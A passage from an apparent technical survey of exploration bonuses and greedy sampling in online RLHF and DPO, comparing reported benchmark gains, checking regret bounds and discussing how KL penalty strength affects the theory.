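For a stored pair, $b_s$ is a fixed number, and it affects training only by shifting the input to the logistic function, which changes the slope. By default, DEPO scales $w_t$ so that a typical $b_s$ is about 0.02, and a shift of that size changes the slope by at most 2 per cent. Two runs that differed only in this uncertainty term should therefore be nearly identical.

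The sign is also puzzling and may be a misprint. As printed, maximising the term raises the probability of the sampler's response, whereas SE-POPO's bonus lowers it. A larger $b_s$ usually flattens the curve, so more uncertain responses get a smaller increase. A minus sign before the logarithm would fit the stated aim better, because training would then lower the probability of uncertain responses slightly less than that of well-tested ones.

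The regret bound has a similar difficulty. In the worst case it is of order $e^{O(S)}d\sqrt T$, where $S$ bounds the length of the reward's parameter vector, so it again contains the exponential factor that SE-POPO removed. The data-dependent version replaces $d\sqrt T$ with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$. It assumes that in every round the feature differences between compared responses have average squared size at least $\gamma$ in each direction. These differences have length at most 1, so $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$ and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the data-dependent bound is therefore never smaller than the worst-case one. The assumption is also strong for a paper about exploration, because it requires sampling to cover every direction in every round.

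The paper measures how evenly the collected pairs spread over feature space, as direct evidence of wider exploration. It reports an effective dimension of 81 per cent of the maximum for DEPO and 73 per cent for DPO, with the ten largest directions holding 59 and 69 per cent of the total respectively. These figures are incompatible under the stated definitions, because if ten of 512 directions hold 59 per cent, the effective dimension can be at most about 6 per cent of the maximum.

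### Changing only the sampler

Two of the papers also tested the source of the second response, which is easier to change than the loss. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* ran iterative DPO with no bonus twice, once with both responses from the current policy and once with the second response from $\pi_0$. After three rounds, the first model beat the starting model 91.2 per cent of the time, and the second beat it 89.4 per cent of the time.

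The table for that comparison seems to swap the two average rewards. It lists $-2.63$ for two draws from the current policy and $-0.02$ for reference pairing, but the text describes the opposite, and the main results list $-0.02$ for ordinary iterative DPO. With the values corrected, reference pairing lowers average reward by 2.6 points. SE-POPO's bonus raises it by only about 0.6 points and win rate by 1.1 points, so the sampler mattered more than the bonus.

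In DEPO's version of the test, sampling two current responses also did better, with a win rate of 92.5 per cent compared with 91.7 for a pair that includes $\pi_0$. Its rewards for the mixed sampler in the last two rounds, $-4.09$ and $-2.63$, exactly match those in the earlier paper (with the swap undone), even though that paper trained DPO and this one trained DEPO. The second test may therefore not be independent of the first.

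These results support the argument about weak rivals more than XPO's argument for reference pairing. However, the runs used a moderate penalty, and reference pairing addresses a problem that arises when the penalty is weak.

### The measured gains

The next table compares the final score of each method with that of iterative DPO run for the same number of rounds. The AlpacaEval-2 scores are again length-controlled and judged by a GPT-4 model. The score on the held-out prompts is the win rate against the starting model, judged by the reward model that labelled the training data.

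| Method and base model | Evaluation | No bonus | With bonus | Difference | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO, Llama-3-8B supervised | AlpacaEval-2 | 36.10 | 40.12 | +4.02 | None |
| SE-POPO, same model | Held-out prompts | 72.37 | 73.33 | +0.96 | None |
| COPO, Zephyr-7B | AlpacaEval-2 | 22.19 | 26.91 | +4.72 | None |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval-2 | 33.17 | 35.54 | +2.37 | None |
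| GEB, Llama-3-8B supervised | AlpacaEval-2 | 25.72 | 24.90 to 28.27 | −0.82 to +2.55 | None |
| GEB, same model | Held-out prompts | 72.89 | 73.90 to 74.55 | +1.0 to +1.7 | 0.9 to 1.1, five runs |
| GEB, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Held-out prompts | 77.49 | 79.60 to 80.60 | +2.1 to +3.1 | 1.0 to 1.3, five runs |
| DEPO, Llama-3-8B supervised | AlpacaEval-2 | 36.14 | 41.56 | +5.42 | About 0.6 |
| DEPO, same model | Held-out prompts | 72.5 | 74.1 | +1.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

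The GEB rows give the range over its three versions under the usual KL penalty.

Nearly every difference is positive, but the AlpacaEval-2 gains are hard to take at face value because the seed noise of 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues reported is as large as most of the gains in the table. The no-bonus score varies far more between papers. Starting from the same supervised Llama-3-8B model, three rounds of DPO reached 25.7 in the GEB experiments, 27.3 in XPO's and 36.1 in SE-POPO's. Two differences in setup could each affect the score more than a bonus does. The reward model that supplied the labels differed, and SE-POPO's runs updated the reference policy after each round, which weakens the KL penalty.

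GEB's repeated runs are the best evidence of a real effect. With five runs per method, the gains on Mistral have p-values between 0.003 and 0.023, and two of the three gains on Llama have p-values below 0.05. Only the strongest would remain significant after correcting for six comparisons, but all six differences are positive and close to those in the original single runs. A gain of 1 to 3 points therefore seems likely when the prompts are similar to those in training and the judge is the one used in training.

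DEPO is the only other method with a reported spread, but that spread may not measure variation between training runs. The DEPO paper gives AlpacaEval-2 scores of 36.14, 38.23 and 40.13 for DPO, XPO and SE-POPO, and the SE-POPO paper had already published 36.10, 38.23 and 40.12. New training runs with a spread of 0.6 would hardly ever match all three scores so closely, so the baseline means were probably taken from the SE-POPO paper.

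The bonus methods had more chances to score well than plain DPO, which has no bonus weight to tune. The SE-POPO paper chose the bonus weights for both SE-POPO and XPO from five starting values by performance on AlpacaEval, the benchmark on which it then reported its largest gain. GEB's main results use the best of five weights. DEPO's default settings scored best in each of its sweeps over the bonus weight and the KL coefficient. If five settings were equivalent and scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five would beat their average by about 1.7 points by chance.

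COPO's baseline scores match those in the SELM paper to two decimals, so its comparison mixes the effect of the bonus with any difference between the two training set-ups. The timing of COPO's lead suggests that this matters. In the first round, the starting model generates all the new responses, so the bonus has not yet influenced which responses are compared. An advantage from finding better responses should therefore grow in later rounds, as the new data arrive. But COPO already led DPO on Zephyr by 5.9 points after the first round, and the lead then shrank to 5.1 and 4.7. On Llama, even with a bonus weight a tenth of the chosen one, COPO led by 2 points after the first round and by only 0.6 after the third.

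The timing of SE-POPO's gains over DPO is mixed evidence that exploration produced them. On held-out prompts, its lead was 0.1 points after the first round, 1.7 after the second and 1.0 after the third, which is consistent with a benefit from exploration. On AlpacaEval prompts scored by the training judge, the lead was already 1.9 points after the first round.

DEPO is the only one of the four methods with a published sweep over the KL coefficient $\eta$. Its win rates on AlpacaEval prompts with the training judge were 92.3, 92.8 and 92.1 per cent at $\eta=10$, 33 and 100, so the strength of the penalty made little difference over a tenfold range. Because the sweep has no DPO runs at the same values, it can't test the theory's prediction that a bonus helps more when the penalty is weak.

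DEPO's headline results use $\eta=33$, while the SE-POPO paper used $\eta=10$ for all its methods. At $\eta=10$, DEPO's 92.3 is no better than the 92.4 it lists for SE-POPO, which weakens DEPO's own claim. The result at DEPO's smallest bonus weight is another reason for caution. DEPO should approach plain DPO as the weight falls, but its average reward on held-out prompts was $-3.89$, well below the $-2.36$ listed for DPO.

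### Why a supposedly ineffective bonus might raise scores

If the formula behind VPO and SELM adds nothing, their reported gains need another explanation. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* attributes them to the changes each method made when turning the formula into a loss. This explanation is correct as far as the algebra goes.

The same paper's experiments also suggest that the bonuses of 2024 may have little effect. The paper reran SELM, XPO and VPO under one set-up with two base models, and the six win rates differed from plain DPO's by between $-1.5$ and $+1.3$ points, with an average of $-0.1$. In three of four tests with other divergences, the uncorrected bonus did worse than no bonus, with a fall from 71.1 to 68.2 per cent in one of them. This is consistent with the argument that the uncorrected bonus holds the policy near $\pi_0$.

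A bonus can also improve the training loss without improving the data. GEB applies its bonus only to rejected responses, so it pushes down the same responses that DPO already pushes down. In all nine comparisons, this gave better results than applying the bonus to all responses. The paper's justification is that rejected responses lie in regions the reference model seldom visits. But if those responses were unexplored, the bonus should raise their probability, and it lowers it. A simpler explanation for the gains is that the bonus strengthens the penalty on rejected responses.

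The generated text changed only slightly, with distinct four-word sequences making up 84.2 per cent of the total for DPO and between 84.2 and 84.5 per cent for the GEB versions. Length may also contribute to the gains. SE-POPO's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,358 characters and DPO's 2,257, and the SE-POPO paper notes that lowering the probability of sampled responses rewards longer ones. COPO's answers on Zephyr also got longer in the last round, while its length-corrected score fell. AlpacaEval's length correction should remove some of this effect, but the win rates from the training judge are not corrected for length.

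The GEB paper also reports tests of two cases in which the starting model seldom finds a good answer. One was a simulated choice among 1,000 options, with the best one in a region of low initial probability. Over 5,000 rounds of 64 draws, DPO settled on an inferior option, while all three versions of GEB found the best one. The description of the experiment gives no value for $\eta$, which largely determines how long unaided sampling would take to find the best option.

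In the other case, the developers trained on 12,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve within two attempts, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. They then gave each model 16 attempts at every test problem.

| Share solved within 16 attempts | DPO | GEB, range of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8 to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6 to 65.8% |
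| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2 to 29.5% |

These gains are larger than most gains on chat benchmarks, and reward-model bias can't explain them because a program checked the training answers. However, the experiment has no repeated runs, and its filter is mild, since it keeps a problem that the model solves 30 per cent of the time about half the time. DEPO's programming results are less favourable. Its lead over DPO on LiveCodeBench was 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and only 1.0 on hard ones, where a method that finds rare solutions should have its largest advantage.

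## October 2025: the proof that greedy sampling is enough

The exploration bonuses of 2025 and 2026 brought small gains on language models at best. The stronger reason to use them was theoretical, because the proof of KL-UCB's logarithmic regret relied on a bonus that made every estimation error positive. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for a learner without a bonus, enhancer or posterior. It also learns from comparisons instead of the numerical ratings KL-UCB uses, and the proof covers both the Bradley–Terry and the general preference model.

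### The algorithm

1. Take the reference policy $\pi_0$ as the current policy.
2. Draw a prompt, then one response from the current policy and one from $\pi_0$.
3. Ask the annotator which response is better.
4. From a fixed set of candidate functions, choose the one that makes all the answers so far most likely.
5. Compute the policy that would be optimal if this estimate were exactly right, and return to step 2.

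Under the Bradley–Terry model, step 5 gives the Gibbs policy of the estimated reward $\hat R$. Under the general preference model, it gives the Nash equilibrium of the game with estimated win probabilities $\hat P$. The algorithm belongs in class (b) because one response in every pair comes from $\pi_0$, however far the current policy has moved from it.

The procedure was hardly new. Xiong and colleagues had run a batched version as the simpler option of GSHF, and XPO becomes very similar when its bonus is zero. But the GSHF theorem for that option also required a large offline dataset with good coverage. Wu and colleagues removed this requirement and improved the rate.

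### The bounded-ratio lemma

The proof starts from a property of Gibbs policies. For any function $f$ with values between 0 and 1,

$$e^{-\eta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_f(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=\frac{e^{\eta f(x,a)}}{Z_f(x)}\;\le\;e^{\eta}.$$

The numerator lies between 1 and $e^\eta$. So does $Z_f$, because it is an average of such numerators over responses from $\pi_0$. The ratio therefore stays within the stated limits. The lemma also covers the general preference model, where the equilibrium is a Gibbs policy with a win probability in place of the reward.

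Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy can put all its probability on one response to each prompt. Two candidate optima may then have no responses in common, so data sampled from one may provide no information about the other. With the penalty, the probability that each candidate assigns to any response is within a factor of $e^\eta$ of its probability under $\pi_0$, so the two candidates' probabilities are within a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ of each other. This second factor is 7.4 at $\eta=1$ and 485 million at $\eta=10$.

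The lemma shows that the KL penalty guarantees coverage. The two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues also used no bonus, but its theorem required $\pi_0$ to cover the important responses.

### The proof under Bradley–Terry

Let $\Delta=\hat R-R^*$ be the error in the estimated reward. Wu and colleagues start from the squared-error bound of Zhao and colleagues, which limits the shortfall to $\eta$ times the average of $\Delta^2$ under a policy $\pi_s$ between the optimal policy and the learner's. The learner never samples from $\pi_s$, so Wu and colleagues have to relate this average to the data the learner has.

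**From rewards to pairs.** An error that is the same for every response does no harm, so the proof subtracts the average error on responses from $\pi_0$, which gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_s,\,a'\sim\pi_0}\Big[\big(\Delta(x,a)-\Delta(x,a')\big)^2\Big].$$

**Change of measure.** The response $a'$ now comes from the policy that the algorithm uses for one side of each pair, but the other response, $a$, still comes from $\pi_s$. By the lemma, the probability of any response under $\pi_s$ is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times its probability under the current policy $\pi_t$. Replacing $\pi_s$ with $\pi_t therefore multiplies the bound by at most $e^{2\eta}$, and the average is then over pairs drawn the same way as those the annotator sees.

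**Sum over rounds.** With high probability, the maximum-likelihood fit has a small total squared error on past pairs. The eluder dimension $d$ limits how often the error on a new pair can still be large, so with $N$ candidate functions and failure probability $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)\big).$$

The main theorem gives the factor as $e^\eta$, but the appendix derives $\eta e^{2\eta}$. The appendix also seems to leave out a square when it converts win probabilities to rewards. Including it would make the constant about five times larger. Neither issue affects the growth in $T$.

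The bounded ratio also guarantees a minimum amount of data on underestimated responses, which KL-UCB used a bonus to obtain. In the three-response example at $\eta=10$, the shortfall is about 50 times as large as $\eta$ times the average squared error under the greedy policy, far below the factor of 485 million that the lemma allows.

### General preferences

The proof is harder for the general preference model because a policy's shortfall depends on the strongest opponent it could face. Let $\hat\pi$ be the equilibrium that the learner computes from $\hat P$, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the true best response to it. Wu and colleagues bound the shortfall by comparing $\hat\pi$ with the policy that does best against $\tilde\pi$. Both policies then face the same opponent, so this becomes an ordinary reward problem where the reward is the chance of beating $\tilde\pi$.

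The learner has an imperfect estimate $\hat P$ of the win probabilities, and it assumes that its opponent is $\hat\pi$ when the actual opponent is $\tilde\pi$. With the KL penalty, $\hat\pi$ is a Gibbs policy built from $\hat P$, and $\tilde\pi$ is one built from the true preferences $P^*$, so the two policies are close when $\hat P$ is accurate. Without the penalty, a tiny error in $\hat P$ could change the best response completely.

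The regret is again logarithmic in $T$, whereas the enhancer method of Ye and colleagues implied $\sqrt T$. But tracking the difference between opponents through the proof makes the bound much larger, with terms of order $\eta e^{3\eta}$ and $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$. At $\eta=1$, the printed multiplier of $d\log(NT/\delta)$ is about 130,000, compared with 80 under Bradley–Terry. Wang and colleagues later reduced the exponent.

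### Learning from a fixed dataset

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for offline training, where the usual protection is pessimism. Their learner fits the stored comparisons and uses the resulting policy directly. Under Bradley–Terry, its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum once the number of comparisons reaches

$$m=\frac{6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C\,\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},\qquad C=\max_{x,a,a'}\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\pi_0(a'\mid x)}{\mu_1(a\mid x)\,\mu_2(a'\mid x)},$$

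where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ generated the two sides of the data. The data only have to cover $\pi_0$, since the lemma then guarantees that they cover the optimal policy too. If all the responses came from $\pi_0$, then $C=1$. With a million candidate functions, 95 per cent confidence, $\eta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 20,000 comparisons. The corresponding formula for general preferences gives 16 million. At $\eta=10$, even the Bradley–Terry figure is 13 trillion.

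This result weakens the online theorem as an argument for online sampling. Since regret is measured only on the computed policy, a learner that always drew both responses from $\pi_0$ would have a shortfall of order $1/t$ after $t$ comparisons, and these shortfalls add up to order $\log T$. So logarithmic regret is possible without ever sampling from the current policy, and the theorem can't explain why online DPO does better than offline DPO in experiments.

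### What the theorem assumes

All the results require rewards between 0 and 1, or win probabilities, which always fall in that range. Stretching the rewards to a range of 5 has the same effect on the lemma as multiplying $\eta$ by 5. The set of candidates must contain the true function and be finite, although Wu and colleagues say standard arguments extend the results to infinite sets.

The proof assumes that in every round the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood fit and computes the exact optimal policy for it. Language-model training does neither, as the runs of Ziegler and colleagues showed. If gradient training makes a rare response much less likely than it would be under the Gibbs formula, the lemma's lower limit no longer applies to it.

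The proof also requires the reference policy to stay fixed, but the policy changed during the SELM and SE-POPO experiments. Without a KL penalty, the bound is infinite.

### A simulation with six actions

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on small linear problems. They drew prompts and six fixed actions as random vectors with five entries between 0 and 1, set $\eta=1$, and averaged five runs. For the Bradley–Terry model, they compared greedy sampling with an optimistic learner that adds the bonus

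$$b\,\big\|\phi(x,a)-\mathbb E_x\,\phi(x,\pi_0)\big\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}},\qquad b=0.3\ \text{or}\ 0.5,$$

to the estimated reward. Both learners took the other response in each pair from $\pi_0$, so the bonus was the only difference between them. This is the controlled comparison that most language-model experiments lacked.

For general preferences, the enhancer was too hard to compute, so Wu and colleagues replaced it with the knock-out tournament of Ye and colleagues, using one or three candidates from the current policy. The tournament doesn't measure uncertainty, and with one candidate there is nothing to select. This half of the simulation therefore compares greedy sampling with other ways of choosing the opponent, and provides little evidence about optimism.

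Regret grew similarly for all the methods. Greedy sampling ended with slightly higher cumulative regret than the optimistic versions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its worse constant. In further runs at $\eta=1$, 2 and 3, greedy sampling converged each time, but these runs did not include an optimistic learner.

The simulated problems are too easy to show whether greedy sampling overlooks good responses. With a uniform reference policy and rewards between 0 and 1, a greedy learner at $\eta=1$ draws each of six actions at least 7 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry rewards without mentioning rescaling. As described, these rewards would average about 3, with a typical gap of about 2 between the best and worst actions. The simulation may therefore correspond to $\eta\approx2$ in the theorem, where the least likely action still appears a few per cent of the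 time. Wu and colleagues ran no language-model experiment and list larger tests as future work.

### Does the Online DPO lower bound contradict it?

Xie and colleagues proved that Online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{\eta/8}$ rounds. Reference-paired sampling without an exploration bonus also gets stuck on the two-response problem used in that proof.

We can restate the problem for the algorithm of Wu and colleagues by giving the learner two candidate reward functions. One is the true reward function, and the other gives both responses the same reward, so its Gibbs policy is $\pi_0$. If the learner breaks ties in favour of equal rewards, it stays at $\pi_0$ for as long as Online DPO does.

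The two theorems are compatible because the regret bound for greedy sampling grows much faster with $\eta$. At $\eta=20$, the construction covers six rounds, while the factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$ in the bound is about $5\times10^{18}$. The eluder dimension of the two-function class grows only like $\log T$, so it can't explain the long wait at large $\eta$.

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factors are fundamental. The two-response problem shows that some exponential factor is unavoidable for their algorithm, at least if ties can be broken the wrong way. A small change to the problem shows this at ordinary penalty strengths. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 instead of 1 and 1/2, and $\pi_0$ writes the better response with probability $e^{-\eta/2}$ instead of $e^{-\eta/8}$. The shortfall at $\pi_0$ is then nearly 1/2, and by the same argument the learner stays at $\pi_0$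 with constant probability for 74 rounds at $\eta=10$ and 11,000 at $\eta=20$.

### What the reference draw contributes

In the two-response problem, $\pi_0$ becomes less useful as $\eta$ grows. The three-response example keeps $\pi_0$ fixed to show the effect of the reference draw. The table gives the average number of rounds before the neglected third response appears in a pair, assuming the estimates don't change in the meantime.

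| $\eta$ | Both from the greedy policy | One greedy, one from $\pi_0$ | Both from $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 56 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 95 | 50 |
| 20 | 102,000 | 100 | 50 |

The reference draw makes little difference at $\eta=1$, but at $\eta=20$ it reduces the total shortfall during the wait from about 39,500 to 39. The learner usually needs several comparisons to correct its estimate, which takes hundreds of rounds with the reference draw and hundreds of thousands without it. Once the estimate has recovered, the greedy policy generates the third response in most rounds, which provides the data to refine the estimate.

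The proof can reflect this advantage with a different change of measure. When one response comes from $\pi_0$, the average squared error of a pair is at least the variance of $\Delta$ under $\pi_0$, whichever policy supplies the other response. The variance under $\pi_s$ is in turn at most $K$ times the variance under $\pi_0$, where $K$ is the largest value of $\pi_s/\pi_0$. Using the exact integral for the shortfall then gives

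$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;\frac{\eta K}{2}\;\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_t,\,a'\sim\pi_0}\Big[\big(\Delta(x,a)-\Delta(x,a')\big)^2\Big],\qquad K\le e^{\eta}.$$

The lemma guarantees $K\le e^\eta$, which improves on $e^{2\eta}$, but $K$ can be much smaller. In the three-response example, it can't exceed 100 because $\pi_0$ gives every response a probability of at least 0.01. In the two-response problem of Xie and colleagues, $K$ is about $e^{\eta/8}$, which matches how long the learner stays stuck. The exponential factor is therefore a worst-case substitute for the coverage of $\pi_0$.

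Logarithmic regret doesn't depend on the reference draw, however. If both responses come from the current policy, the proof can subtract the average error under that policy instead, and the factor is again $e^{2\eta}$. Wang and colleagues also proved logarithmic regret, up to an extra logarithm, for greedy sampling with numerical ratings, where the learner draws one response from its current policy and none from $\pi_0$. But in these versions good coverage by $\pi_0$ no longer helps directly, because a response may be far rarer under the current policy than under $\pi_0$. This supports Xie and colleagues' reason for reference pairing.

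### Is reference-paired sampling a form of exploration?

Reference-paired sampling draws from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what the learner has already compared, so it doesn't steer towards uncertain responses. The guarantee from Wu and colleagues is therefore for passive exploration. The sampling still changes which responses the learner compares, and under a weak penalty it can matter far more than the randomness of the current policy.

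*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) gives a later theorem that uses a sampler chosen for its coverage. One player follows the greedy equilibrium policy while the opponent "explores using the coverage policy", which by assumption covers the relevant features well. The stated regret is of order $\eta(\log T)^2$, with no exponential dependence on $\eta$. This opponent is closer to auxiliary exploration, because someone has to find a policy with that coverage, and a supervised model serving as $\pi_0$ may not have it.

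Using different policies for the two responses can also help for reasons unrelated to exploration, so a gain from mixing samplers is not by itself evidence of better exploration. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studies response sets small enough to sample uniformly and does not address exploration. Its samplers still converge faster when they favour pairs whose outcome is hard to learn from, weighting each pair by the inverse slope of the logistic function at its reward difference.

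The usual regret leaves out the loss from drawing one response from the reference policy $\pi_0$. In the three-response example at $\eta=10$, $\pi_0$ is 0.31 below the optimum, so if users saw both responses and the regret counted both, it would grow in proportion to $T$. With paid annotators, the main drawback is the weak-rival problem that SE-POPO was designed to avoid.

### Which earlier proofs could drop their device

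The new proof can replace several earlier ones under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1. The table shows how the number of comparisons depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the function class.

| Method | Device in the proof | With the device | With greedy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSHF | Enhancer | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $\eta e^{2\eta}/\varepsilon$ |
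| KL-UCB, numerical ratings | Bonus | $\eta/\varepsilon$ | $\eta e^{2\eta}/\varepsilon$ |
| VPO, parameter length up to 1 | Bonus | $e^{2\eta}/\varepsilon^2$ | $\eta e^{2\eta}/\varepsilon$ |
| XPO | Bonus and reference pairing | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $\eta e^{2\eta}/\varepsilon$ |

The KL-UCB entry uses the ratings version of greedy sampling from Wang and colleagues. Dropping the bonus there makes the guarantee worse by a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ and does not improve the rate, but the learner no longer has to calculate a confidence bound.

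Dropping the enhancer from GSHF improves the rate but adds the exponential factor. If the other constants are equal, the greedy guarantee is better when the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.14 at $\eta=1$, or below $2\times10^{-10}$ at $\eta=10$. The same trade-off applies to the enhancer of Ye and colleagues under general preferences, where the original greedy proof has a larger exponential factor.

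VPO would lose the least by replacing its bonus with greedy sampling. Its bound already contains $e^{2\eta}$, so its dependence on $\eta$ is no better than that of the greedy bound, and the greedy bound has a better dependence on $\varepsilon$. The same holds for SELM if the limit on its log-ratios is $\eta$. These comparisons are between upper bounds, and VPO solves the two-response problem on which the greedy learner gets stuck, so a sharper analysis might still show that its bonus helps.

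XPO's bonus is harder to replace. XPO's guarantee has no explicit exponential in $\eta$, and the two-response problem shows that the same sampling rule without the bonus can't have such a guarantee. The greedy regret bound also can't recover SE-POPO's theorem, which requires $\eta$ to grow faster than $\sqrt T$. The greedy bound would then grow faster than any power of $T$.

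## 2026: how strong the KL penalty must be

Greedy sampling works without a bonus, but its guarantee contains a factor exponential in $\eta$, so the guarantee is useful only when the KL penalty is fairly strong. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues shortened the proof and worked out when the greedy bound is better than the bound for an optimistic learner. Other 2026 papers prove limits that apply to every algorithm, replace the KL divergence with other penalties, or judge the learner only by its top-ranked response.

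### A proof without the eluder dimension

Wang and colleagues remove the original proof's dependence on the eluder dimension $d$ by comparing the learner with all its past policies instead of only the current one.

Suppose the learner draws one response per round from its greedy policy $\pi_t$ and gets a numerical rating. Let $\Delta_t=\hat R_t-R^*$ be the error in its reward estimate. As in the earlier proofs, the shortfall in round $t$ is at most $\eta$ times the average of $\Delta_t^2$ under some policy $\pi_s$ between $\pi_t$ and the optimal policy. The rest of the proof has four steps.

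1. With high probability, the least-squares fit has a small total error under the policies that generated the data. For $N$ candidate reward functions,
$$\sum_{i<t}\mathbb E_{\pi_i}\big[\Delta_t^2\big]\le 72\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$
2. Both $\pi_s$ and every past policy $\pi_i$ are Gibbs policies for rewards between 0 and 1. The average of $\Delta_t^2$ under $\pi_s$ is therefore at most $e^{2\eta}$ times its average under $\pi_i$, for every $i$.
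3. Averaging this inequality over the $t-1$ past rounds gives
$$\mathbb E_{\pi_s}\big[\Delta_t^2\big]\le\frac{72\,e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$
4. The sum of $1/(t-1)$ over rounds grows like $\log T$, so
$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le\eta+72\,\eta e^{2\eta}(1+\log T)\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$

The eluder dimension isn't needed because every past round provides some evidence about every response. No past policy gave any response less than $e^{-2\eta}$ times its probability under $\pi_s$.

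The same argument gives regret of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T\log(NT/\delta)$ for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, with one response drawn from $\pi_0$. For general preferences the factor is $\eta e^{3\eta}$, down from $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$ in the original proof.

The constants are still large. With a million candidates, a million rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for ratings is about 465,000 at $\eta=1$ and 6.9 million at $\eta=2$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy can't fall short by more than $\eta/2$ per round, which limits the total to 500,000 at $\eta=1$ and one million at $\eta=2$, so the theorem is informative here only for $\eta$ up to about 1.

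### Where the greedy and optimistic bounds cross

KL-UCB, the optimistic algorithm with a bonus, has regret of order $\eta\,d\log(NT/\delta)$. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller when

$$e^{2\eta}\log T<d.$$

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with their own uncertainty-seeking algorithm. In this comparison, the left-hand side becomes $e^{3\eta}\log T$. The table shows how large $d$ must be for the greedy bound to be smaller after one million rounds.

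| $\eta$ | Ratings or Bradley–Terry | General preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 280 |
| 3 | 5,600 | 110,000 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 45 million |
| 10 | 6.7 billion | 150 trillion |

$d$ is a sum of $T$ terms that are each at most 1, so it can't exceed $T$, the number of rounds. After a million rounds, the Bradley–Terry condition therefore fails for every class of reward functions if $\eta$ is above 5.6. For rewards linear in $k$ features, $d$ is roughly $k\log T$, and the condition becomes $e^{2\eta}<k$. With 512 features, the number DEPO uses, $\eta$ must be below about 3.1 for the condition to hold.

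Part of the greedy advantage at small $\eta$ comes from a loose analysis of optimism. Ji and colleagues studied a bandit with $K$ unrelated actions and improved KL-UCB's bound to order $\eta K\log^2T$. In that setting $\log N$ is about $K\log T$, so the greedy theorem gives $\eta e^{2\eta}K\log^2T$, which is larger at every $\eta$. A tighter analysis of KL-UCB might also shift or remove the crossover for other classes.

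The crossover also comes from comparing upper bounds, so it doesn't show that greedy sampling performs badly above it. The two-response problem gives firmer evidence that it eventually does. With rewards of 1 and 0, a greedy learner that breaks ties the wrong way has a constant chance of losing about $\tfrac14e^{\eta/2}$ before it first draws the better response. This loss is 37 at $\eta=10$, 5,500 at $\eta=20$ and 820,000 at $\eta=30$, while KL-UCB's bound grows only in proportion to $\eta$. Greedy sampling therefore does worse than KL-UCB when the penalty is weak enough, but possibly only at a much larger $\eta$ than the table suggests.

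Reference-paired sampling can move the crossover a long way. Let $\rho$ be the largest ratio of $\pi_s$ to $\pi_0$ for any response. With one response in each pair from $\pi_0$, $\rho$ can replace $e^{2\eta}$ in the bound, and averaging over past rounds as in step 3 gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(\eta\,\rho\,\log T\,\log(NT/\delta)\big),\qquad\rho\le e^\eta.$$

The strength of the penalty matters less when the reference policy produces good responses fairly often. In the three-response example, $\rho$ can't exceed 100, so after a million rounds the greedy bound is smaller whenever $d$ is above about 1,400, even at $\eta=20$.

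### A simulated crossover and a compromise

Wang and colleagues tested the crossover on a small problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. They ran greedy sampling and KL-UCB for 5,000 rounds at ten values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000, with ten random seeds each. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate $\eta$, and KL-UCB had lower regret at large $\eta$, where the greedy policy could stay concentrated on inferior actions.

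This matches the predicted direction, but the bounds only partly explain it. With nine context–action pairs, $d$ is at most about 70. The condition requires $d$ to exceed 63 at $\eta=1$ and 3,400 at $\eta=3$, so the theory can't account for a greedy advantage at moderate $\eta$. A simpler explanation is that a bonus uses rounds on actions just because they are untested, which is wasteful when ordinary sampling would soon test them anyway. The feedback consisted of ratings, so greedy sampling also had no reference draws to help it at large $\eta$.

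For comparisons, the same paper analyses a compromise that keeps the main policy greedy and explores only through the second response. After drawing $a^1$ from the greedy policy, the learner chooses the response whose comparison with $a^1$ is most uncertain:

$$a^2=\arg\max_{a}\;U_t(x,a^1,a).$$

This removes the exponential factor. Up to logarithms, regret is of order $\eta d$ or $\sqrt{dT}$, whichever is smaller. In the two-response problem, the rule pairs the worse response with the better one immediately. It resembles the enhancer of Xiong and colleagues but has no KL limit and a faster rate. A bonus in the main policy is therefore unnecessary if the learner can choose the second response well. However, the rule must search every possible response, which is infeasible for a language model. Sampling a few candidates instead would bring back the dependence on what the model already produces.

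### Limits on every algorithm

Ji and colleagues also proved lower bounds for the bandit with $K$ actions and numerical ratings. The behaviour changes at $\eta=\sqrt{T/K}$.

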